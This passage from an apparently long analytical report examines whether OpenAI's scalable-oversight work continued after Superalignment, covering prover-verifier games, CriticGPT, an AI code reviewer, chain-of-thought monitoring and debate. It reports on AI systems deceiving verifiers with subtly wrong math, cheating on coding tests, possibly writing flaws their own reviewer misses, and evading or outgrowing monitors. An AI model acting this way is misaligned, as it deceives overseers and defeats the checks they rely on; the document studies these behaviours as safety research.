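4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state and repeat steps 2 and 3.

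A trick that fooled the verifier in one round tends to fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the post that announced the research, gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky solution was correct until the last step, where it gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic was now correct, so a reader could find the mistake only by going back to the question.

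Kirchner and colleagues define success by two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts all its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Neural networks can't meet either standard perfectly, so the researchers looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions but few deceptive ones.

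The theoretical version of the game has one reward function for each player. Let h be the helpful solution to a problem and s the sneaky one. The verifier's score for a solution is v, between 0 and 1, and c is 1 if the solution's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The rewards, averaged over all problems, are:

verifier's reward = −½ × l(v(h), c(h)) − ½ × l(v(s), c(s))

prover's reward = ½ × r(v(h), c(h)) + ½ × r(v(s), 1 − c(s))

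The penalty l is zero only when the score matches the correctness, so the verifier does best by giving 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every wrong one. The prover's reward r depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution suits the prover's role. The sneaky prover's reward uses 1 − c(s) because its role is to produce wrong solutions. A solution that suits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among suitable solutions, more convincing ones get higher rewards.

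Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. In such an equilibrium, the verifier commits first to a way of scoring, taking into account that the prover will then respond in whatever way earns the most reward, and neither player can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that the prover could be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of a real language model. It also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

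The researchers tried several practical versions of the prover's reward. The most successful one gives −1 for any solution that scores below average, whatever the prover's role. If a solution scores above average, the reward is the amount by which it exceeds the average, positive if the solution suits the role and negative if it does not. For example, a wrong solution that scores 1.5 above average gives the sneaky prover a reward of 1.5 and the helpful prover −1.5.

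Another version of the reward gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit the prover's role and gave every other solution the verifier's score. With this reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to fool later verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the math.

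### Results on school math

The researchers used grade-school math problems with known answers, including about 100,000 they generated with ChatGPT. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The sneaky prover generally needed more training with each round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the verifier was becoming more robust.

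The method depended on the difference in size between the models. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspected that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

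To find out whether the solutions were also easier for people to check, the researchers asked 75 of the contractors who rate OpenAI's models to judge them. The contractors had up to 45 seconds per solution and made 15,983 judgments. For comparison, they also judged solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer. That prover became very accurate, but it solved each problem in several different ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

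People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of training. By the end, the solutions were as legible as before this training, and many more were correct. This is fairly strong evidence that a small model can stand in for hurried human readers, at least in school math.

The evidence about deception is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions during training. That result comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. If the finding is correct, training makes the model's solutions easier to check in its helpful role but also makes it better at deceiving people in its sneaky role. An overseer who did not know which role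 the model was playing would need protection from that deception, and the main trial did not test for it.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover, which was trained to make its solutions easy to check, gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. A company might drop the method because of this loss even if it worked well as oversight, since few developers would give up half of their model's progress in math.

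In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report a tax of 20 percentage points. The legible model reached 60% accuracy, while the one trained only to be correct reached 80%. Kim and Lee, who worked at KAIST, a South Korean university, tried to remove the tax by dividing the prover's job between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, and is rewarded for keeping the same answer. The game also has a sneaky translator, which receives the true answer and tries to argue for a different one.

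Kirchner and colleagues had suggested separating the two jobs. They thought this might improve accuracy, and they warned that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model more likely to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tested the idea with much smaller models than OpenAI's, on 1,024 school math problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
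| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the tax, but the comparison may exaggerate the translator's benefit, because the ordinary game in this experiment achieved only about a quarter of the solver's improvement (12.7 of 47.4 points), compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary prover may also have performed worse because it could not reason before writing its proof.

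The study did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to judge, only whether the solutions became shorter and more structured, which they did. A translation also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer, so it could help a reader check the answer without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. The study shows that researchers outside the large labs are still working on prover-verifier games, but it is not evidence of how much effort OpenAI now puts into such games.

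### When the work was done and what its authors called it

The Superalignment Games team's paper came out two months after OpenAI closed Superalignment, but it contains some clues about when the team did the work. The prover's prompt includes the date February 5, 2024, and the bibliography lists web pages consulted on May 20 and May 29. The date in the prompt may not be exact, but the experiments probably began well before the closure, and the writing continued for at least 12 days after it. The paper is good evidence that OpenAI let the researchers finish and publish a project, but weak evidence that anyone started a new one.

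Kirchner and colleagues call the game "a promising candidate for a scalable oversight method" in their introduction, but they do not use the term "scalable oversight" in the abstract. A search for the term limited to titles and abstracts would therefore miss the paper.

The paper's content passes the three-part test for scalable oversight. The verifier is weaker than the prover, the training gives the judge solutions that are easier to check, and the authors hope the method will help people supervise superhuman models. The method's main weakness is that training needs problems with known answers. For questions nobody can answer, researchers would have to hope that a model trained on math would also write legible solutions in other domains, which the experiment did not test.

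### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) credits CriticGPT to the "superalignment scalable oversight team". Superalignment therefore contained at least two named subgroups, although Nat McAleese and Jan Leike co-wrote both papers. Like the other paper, this one uses the term "scalable oversight" in the text but not in the abstract.

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that read a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually code, and wrote comments on the errors it found. It extended OpenAI's 2022 research on critiques to larger models and real user requests. OpenAI intended it for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. If they miss a bug, training can reward the model for code that doesn't work.

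Training a critic raises a similar problem, because a rater who cannot find the bug also cannot tell whether a critique has found it. McAleese and colleagues solved this by having contractors insert the bugs themselves:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and writes an explanation of it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
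3. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what they should mention.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains CriticGPT to write critiques that it scores highly.

The resulting critic caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues note that better reviewers surely exist, but these people came from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

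The results on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself were more modest. McAleese and colleagues write in their abstract that raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same percentage for how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ordinary ChatGPT's. Both comparisons may have produced 63%, but only the comparison with people shows that the critic could add something to human review.

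CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs. People working with it wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did by itself. The method also helped outside code. When the critic found fault with ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", a person who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

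The researchers did not test whether this help leads to better-trained models, which was the ultimate aim. They regarded critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, a plan in which people use AI assistants to evaluate a more capable model, then use that model to help evaluate the next one. In the announcement, six weeks after it closed Superalignment, OpenAI wrote that it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its rating process. The company had therefore at least announced a use for the method that did not depend on the team.

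### The code reviewer

The clearest later use of the method at OpenAI is in software development. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025), a post on OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog, describes an AI that reviews code written by people and by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that developers can inspect before accepting.

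Maja Trębacz is the only one of CriticGPT's six authors who also signed the post. She and her colleagues write that earlier research such as CriticGPT "shaped our methods" but was designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment. This is direct evidence that the code reviewer developed from CriticGPT, and the changes they made match limitations that McAleese and colleagues had listed. CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not look through the rest of a program.

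| | CriticGPT (2024) | Code reviewer (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A short answer from ChatGPT | A proposed change, with access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code |
| Who uses its comments | Contractors who rate answers for training | Software developers |
| Main purpose | Better training data | Fewer bugs in working software |
| Relation to the AI that wrote the code | A separately trained critic from the same model family | The same model performing a different task |

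The reviewer was in wide use by late 2025:

- It commented on 36% of the pull requests that the cloud version of Codex had written entirely by itself.
- Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.
- Outside OpenAI, it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day as of October 2025.

These figures show that developers found many of the comments useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed. The 46% covers only comments the reviewer made, so it would stay the same even if the reviewer overlooked a whole category of errors.

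Developers' needs also changed what the reviewer tries to do. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost of checking the comment and the risk of a false alarm:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take up 60 minutes of a developer's time later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 20 minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected net benefit of 10 minutes (30 − 10 − 10). At a 25% chance, it has an expected net loss of 10 minutes (15 − 10 − 15), so the reviewer should not make it.

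This is sensible for ordinary bugs, because developers soon ignore a tool that gives too many false alarms. It is less suitable for catching an AI that deliberately hides a flaw, since a faint suspicion might be the only warning. Developers can tell the reviewer to report more. When OpenAI trains its coding models, it also uses separate automated checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms, but outsiders don't know how closely these checks resemble CriticGPT.

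### Whether the code reviewer continues the agenda

Trębacz and colleagues never use the term "scalable oversight" in their post, but Trębacz introduced the same work as "scalable oversight in practice" in her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, published the talk on a page dated one day before the post. In the talk, she also mentioned that data from the reviewer's use could support recursive reward modeling. An analyst searching for "scalable oversight" would find the talk but miss the post.

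The reviewer meets the first condition of the test when it checks code written by AI. Skilled developers could find many of the bugs themselves, but not in the time they have. Trębacz recalled several times when she thought a comment on her own old code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that Codex was right. Checking code written by a person falls outside the agenda, because no AI is being supervised. The figure of 100,000 pull requests a day therefore overstates the amount of AI oversight, since it includes both kinds of code.

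The second condition requires that the overseer get help. A developer who reads a comment and decides what to do about it clearly gets help. But developers often use Codex to make the suggested changes, and one who accepts both the comment and the correction without reading them isn't overseeing anything. Trębacz said that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer to verify their code, which she and her colleagues consider a serious risk.

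The evidence on the third condition, which concerns intentions, is mixed. Superalignment's explicit goal was to supervise future superintelligence. Trębacz and colleagues write that the work "is not about preparing for a distant future", and point to the defects it has already found. But they also argue that as models get better at producing code, their ability to check it and support human judgment must grow too. In her talk, Trębacz said that people's ability to verify code has to keep up with AI's ability to produce it. This is enough to meet the condition, although the main purpose has moved towards current products.

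A more technical objection is that Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and review it, so the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. The model might also learn to write code with flaws that its own reviews miss. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this risk and monitor it by comparing how often the reviewer usefully flags problems in Codex's code and in human code. So far they consider it similarly effective on both.

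Two other results give some reason for doubt. When Trębacz and colleagues limited the reviewer's computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Kirchner and colleagues had found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. That experiment involved math and deliberate deception, so it does not show that the code reviewer fails. But it does suggest that using one model for both jobs removes an advantage the 2024 researchers had relied on.

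OpenAI's work on AI critics therefore fits "narrowed" better than "continued" or "stopped". The company kept the method, greatly expanded its use and improved it in ways the original researchers had called for, but it concentrated on code and gave priority to what developers need now. The post does not show whether OpenAI now assigns more or fewer researchers to the method.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that no frontier lab was known to use scalable-oversight protocols in production. Given this case, that is true only if the definition of such protocols excludes AI code review.

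### The reported "universal verifier"

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, press reports described what sounded like a successor to the prover-verifier game. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, drawing on The Information's *Inside OpenAI’s Rocky Path to GPT-5*, reported that the company was increasingly using a "universal verifier" in reinforcement learning to rate a model's answers automatically, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI had reportedly also used it for an experimental model that achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

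OpenAI's public descriptions of the Olympiad model are compatible with this report but do not confirm it. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the model's developers discuss using general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal proof-checking software. OpenAI also said, according to another article in The Decoder, that the model benefited from general advances in reinforcement learning and compute. A learned verifier could be one of those advances, but so could several other methods.

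The word "verifier" is weak evidence of a link to the 2024 paper. Researchers use it for many systems that check answers, and a lab could build one by simply asking a language model to grade another model's work. To establish descent, outsiders would need more specific evidence:

- an account from OpenAI, or from someone who worked on the system, of how it was trained;
- a citation, shared code or a researcher who worked on both projects and describes the connection;
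- training against deliberately deceptive answers, like those of the sneaky prover;
- a verifier weaker than the model it scores, which OpenAI used to make the model's answers easier to check.

A citation or shared code would show that the universal verifier came from the earlier work. Training with deceptive examples and a verifier weaker than the prover would show that OpenAI had kept the method itself, not just the general idea of automated grading.

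Even if the universal verifier were proven to descend from the prover-verifier work, it might not count as scalable oversight. Kirchner and colleagues used the verifier's scores to produce solutions that people could judge more easily. If the universal verifier only improves a model's answers during training, it doesn't help human overseers and so fails the second condition. OpenAI would then have kept a technique from its Superalignment research but used it for a different purpose.

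## Chain-of-thought monitoring: whether it is scalable oversight under another name

By March 2025 Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had co-written OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, were working on chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI has since built tests for the method and applied it to its own coding agents and to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. If monitoring is a form of scalable oversight, OpenAI continued the agenda after closing Superalignment and probably expanded it. Otherwise, some of the agenda's researchers switched to a different idea, and much less of the old work is left.

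### What the monitor reads and what happens to a flag

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Developers mostly reward the final result, not the reasoning, so the reasoning may include intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads this reasoning together with other relevant information and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. The developer can then block the flagged response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth.

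Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. On hard tasks, today's models need written reasoning as working memory, because they cannot carry out a long series of steps in their internal calculations alone. On easier tasks, they often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. The first reason matters more for safety, since the most harmful things a model could do probably require planning.

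OpenAI has used a monitor on its internal coding agents, covering tens of millions of sessions over five months, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and OpenAI's Safety Oversight and security teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, though employees may have noticed only the obvious cases.

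### The March 2025 study

Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model from the same family as OpenAI's o3-mini. The reasoning model worked on programming problems in which it had to change code until a set of tests passed, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. One version of the monitor saw only the model's actions and outputs, and the other also saw its reasoning.

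The monitor caught about 60% of the cheating without access to the model's reasoning and about 95% with it. When OpenAI announced the study, it used this result to suggest that monitoring might be one of the few tools people will have for overseeing superhuman models.

The result is good evidence that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one in this setting. A monitor that could not have written the code may still understand a plan to cheat written in plain English. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini is small compared with the one Superalignment was preparing for, and people can define and check for cheating on a programming test.

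### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a broader way to measure how well monitoring works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the post that introduced the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The property may be harmless, such as whether the model relied on a hint. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments in all, of three kinds:

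- In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the task and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a math problem that only certain theorems can solve, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations concern something researchers can measure reliably in the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

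The main score multiplies two rates:

score = share of true cases flagged × share of other cases correctly left alone

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and leaves 80% of the honest work unflagged scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it leaves no honest work unflagged.

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The main exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

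Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, although the company warned that much larger runs might. Model size mattered more. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model requires extra computation or slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A developer would accept this tax for the same reason as the legibility tax in prover-verifier games, to get work that a weaker overseer can follow. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

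OpenAI later announced on its alignment blog that it had released much of the test suite and added results to the risk documents for older models, going back to o3. Outsiders can now track monitorability from one model to the next, which they cannot do for the number of researchers working on oversight.

### OpenAI's statements on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The longer system card calls this a "substantial decrease", as Gizmodo noted. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had reported that its training was not meaningfully harming monitorability.

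OpenAI regards alignment, meaning how well the model behaves in the first place, as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It still extended monitoring to every outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, although it said this takes significant compute. It also described keeping reasoning monitorable as a core goal of its research program, but concluded that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment that go beyond reading the model's reasoning.

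Astra was better aligned than Sol in OpenAI's own evaluations. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags do not by themselves prove that a model behaves better, because monitors can miss misbehaviour and models can sometimes evade them.

Some outside researchers worried more about later models than about Astra. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who estimated the company's safety departures in 2024, urged its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

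### Applying the test for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight must meet three conditions: the overseer is weaker or less informed than the system, the method gives the overseer help it would otherwise lack, and the method is meant to keep working as the gap grows. The March 2025 study clearly meets the first condition. OpenAI also hopes for methods that let "trusted but weaker monitors" oversee stronger models that may not be trustworthy.

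Chain-of-thought monitoring fits the definition of scalable oversight less neatly in daily practice. In 2026, OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, to monitor its internal coding agents, although it also used older models, so the monitor was not always weaker than the agents. The employees who review the alerts are still less informed than the agents, since nobody could read tens of millions of coding sessions. The monitor and employees together can therefore meet the condition that the overseer be weaker or less informed than the system, even when the monitor alone does not.

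Most of the disagreement is about what counts as help. Suppose a model makes an honest mistake in a long mathematical proof. Its reasoning shows no bad intent, so a monitor looking for misbehaviour has nothing to flag, and a person who cannot follow the proof is no better able to judge it. An AI critic might point to the faulty line. If the model instead writes in its reasoning that the proof has a gap and that it will not mention it in the answer, the monitor could catch that even if neither it nor the person understood the proof.

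Monitoring therefore gives the overseer more information but no new way to judge a hard answer. It catches only problems that appear in the model's written reasoning. Debate and AI critics are meant to help with honest mistakes as well as deception, and their results can also serve as a training signal. OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the ratings it used in training, while a monitor's flags mainly lead to blocking or review.

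The information can still be valuable. A monitor that picks out about 1,000 conversations helps OpenAI's reviewers much as the second AI helps the lawyers with their long contract. OpenAI also experimented with asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint, and reading its reasoning about those too. This generally made the model easier to monitor.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) even treats monitoring as the more ambitious method. It starts from sandwiching trials like the one by Bowman and colleagues, which work reasonably well while people can still recognize a good answer. Monitoring is for tasks where checking the answer is no longer enough, because a plausible result could conceal a bad intention. But the paper concedes that monitoring scales only if the model actually uses its written reasoning to reach its decisions.

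On paper, monitoring meets the third condition, which concerns intentions, because OpenAI wants monitorability to hold up as models grow and do more important work. There is also a technical reason for hope. Harder tasks require longer chains of steps, and today's models must write down at least part of a long chain, so a more capable model working on a harder problem might still leave plenty to read.

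However, Korbak and colleagues warn that monitorability may depend on how developers train models today, and that new architectures could remove the need to reason in words. In *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, published the same year, Baker (2025) called the method a "possibly fragile" opportunity. The results for Astra make this concern more pressing. A method that depends on readable reasoning might stop working around the time people need it most.

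Excluding monitoring for this reason alone would be unfair, because other oversight methods also get worse as the gap between overseer and system widens. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarizes a study that measured this gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, across four oversight games, including debate. Even when researchers chained several overseers together, they succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about 10 points out of 11. Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which could remain true however capable models become, while monitoring depends on a feature of current models that their developers could remove next year.

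### Where the idea came from

The people involved suggest some continuity with the older agenda. Baker is a senior author of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate at OpenAI and DeepMind, is also an author. Samuel Bowman, whose team ran the sandwiching trial, endorsed the paper, as did Ilya Sutskever, Superalignment's former co-leader. But researchers can support more than one agenda, so their involvement is weak evidence that monitoring belongs to the older one.

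Stanford AI Lab's 2026 history of the method gives it a different origin. In this account, monitoring came from engineers' need to catch rare failures in complex systems that are already running, and researchers combined it with earlier work on getting models to explain their answers. In 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed automated "oversight tools" that would scan a model's reasoning. In November 2023 Naihin and colleagues showed that reading an agent's written thoughts helped a monitor catch unsafe behaviour. The phrase "CoT monitoring" first appeared in a March 2025 research paper by Baker and colleagues, and about 30 papers used it within a year.

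The lab cautions that the idea may have spread through private conversations, which a history of published papers could not trace. But on the published record, monitoring did not begin at Superalignment or grow out of debate or prover-verifier games. OpenAI also later hired three people who worked elsewhere when the 2025 paper appeared: Korbak and Jasmine Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI fired all three in autumn 2026.

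### How researchers classify monitoring

OpenAI has mostly described monitoring separately from scalable oversight. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* listed the research that the team wanted to fund and described scalable oversight as using AI to help people evaluate other systems' outputs on complex tasks. It put the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought, which monitoring depends on, under a separate heading for "many other research directions". Two years later, in the post on measuring monitorability, OpenAI called its aim "scalable control". The wording matters because AI control aims to contain a model, which does not require anyone to judge whether a difficult answer is right.

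*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a review of the whole field by the research consultancy Arb Research, also puts monitoring and scalable oversight in different categories. It lists chain-of-thought monitoring under "Black-box safety", which covers understanding and controlling how current models behave, and names Baker and Gao among the researchers. Debate and weak-to-strong generalization appear in a later group called "Make AI solve it". The review also states that Superalignment has "no named successor" at OpenAI. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and do not claim to be specialists in most of the subjects, so their categories reflect a quick reading of the field.

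Other researchers do place monitoring within scalable oversight. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems more capable than their evaluators, and states that its monitor experiments "reside within this framing". Monitoring qualifies more easily under this definition because it includes the first condition of the test but not the second. *Thinking Out Loud* discusses its monitoring experiments, which it models on weak-to-strong supervision, under the heading "Scalable Oversight".

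A third group of sources uses looser language that could support either view. Korbak and colleagues compare monitoring with "all other known AI oversight methods", and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls it "a powerful new tool for oversight" in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses the word in its title. Any supervision of an AI, including RLHF, is oversight in the ordinary sense, so these uses don't establish that monitoring is *scalable* oversight. In an offer to supervise research projects, Korbak and Carroll described their interests as "AI control and scalable oversight", especially techniques based on chain-of-thought monitoring, but did not say which of the two fields monitoring belonged to.

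Labels on OpenAI's website do not help much either. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists the company's safety news, includes an October 2026 post called *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The post is labeled "Security", so a count by category would group it with posts on other security subjects.

### How the classification changes the verdict on OpenAI

The same facts about OpenAI support two different verdicts, depending on whether monitoring counts.

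| | If monitoring counts as scalable oversight | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong authors known to be on the agenda at OpenAI in March 2025 | At least 2 of 12 | None |
| Main public evidence of later work | The March 2025 study, the monitorability tests, monitoring of Astra and the code reviewer | The code reviewer |
| Outcome for the agenda at OpenAI | Continued, with a different main method | Narrowed |
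| Meaning of the Astra results | The agenda's main method at OpenAI is getting weaker | A different safety method is getting weaker |

If chain-of-thought monitoring counts as scalable oversight, OpenAI closed a team but went on studying how weaker overseers can supervise stronger models, and it now uses the results much more widely than Superalignment did. If it doesn't count, OpenAI moved from methods that rely on answers being easier to check than to produce, such as Superalignment's critics and prover-verifier games, to one that relies on models continuing to reason in words that others can read. OpenAI could have made that change for good reasons, since reasoning models gave it a promising method that had barely existed in 2023, but it would still have reduced its work on the original question of how to judge answers that nobody can check.

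A fair count needs a separate line for weak-to-strong generalization, and it should have one for monitoring too. Monitoring addresses much the same problem as scalable oversight, so leaving it out would exaggerate OpenAI's retreat, but combining it with the work on critics and debate would hide a real change in methods. A separate line would also show that growth in monitoring cannot make up for everything lost elsewhere, because a monitor cannot find an honest mistake in an answer too hard for it to understand.

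OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment partly to changes in how the company grades answers during reinforcement learning. If AI critics or similar methods help with that grading, OpenAI may be doing more scalable oversight than either column of the table shows, as part of ordinary training and without a name that outsiders could search for.

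## Debate: work that changed laboratories, changed names or stayed unpublished

Debate began at OpenAI in 2018, but much of the best-documented research on it now comes from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Google DeepMind has also changed what it calls this kind of research, and it has not published most of its recent debate experiments. An outsider who watched only OpenAI, searched only for "scalable oversight" or counted only papers could easily conclude that researchers had lost interest in debate.

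### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei describe a game for two models and a human judge. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible destination.

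Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who invented the method, hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a model that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so the best strategy is to be honest. They acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" also gives a mathematical reason for hope. A judge with limited time can normally check only answers that come with a short proof. If two perfect debaters argue before that judge, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class containing the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

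Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses the half he thinks she has miscounted. They keep dividing the range this way until, after about 30 divisions, they disagree about a single number. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

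The 2018 experiment was much simpler than a debate in words. Two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### The researchers who took debate elsewhere

Irving had moved to DeepMind by 2023. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists him at the UK AI Security Institute. Amodei now runs Anthropic. At least two of the three people who proposed debate have therefore left OpenAI, and Irving has worked on it at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK institute.

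DeepMind's researchers started by improving the theory. The 2018 result assumes perfect debaters, but real models have limited computing power. In their version, doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against a dishonest one with unlimited power.

Researchers outside the large labs tested debate with human debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier trials with only one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team for the new trial, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters argued over questions about a story that the judge had not read.

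The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges were significantly more accurate with two debaters, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that many of the errors in consultancy occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But the trial covered only one kind of task, and debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

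### Google DeepMind's 2024 experiment

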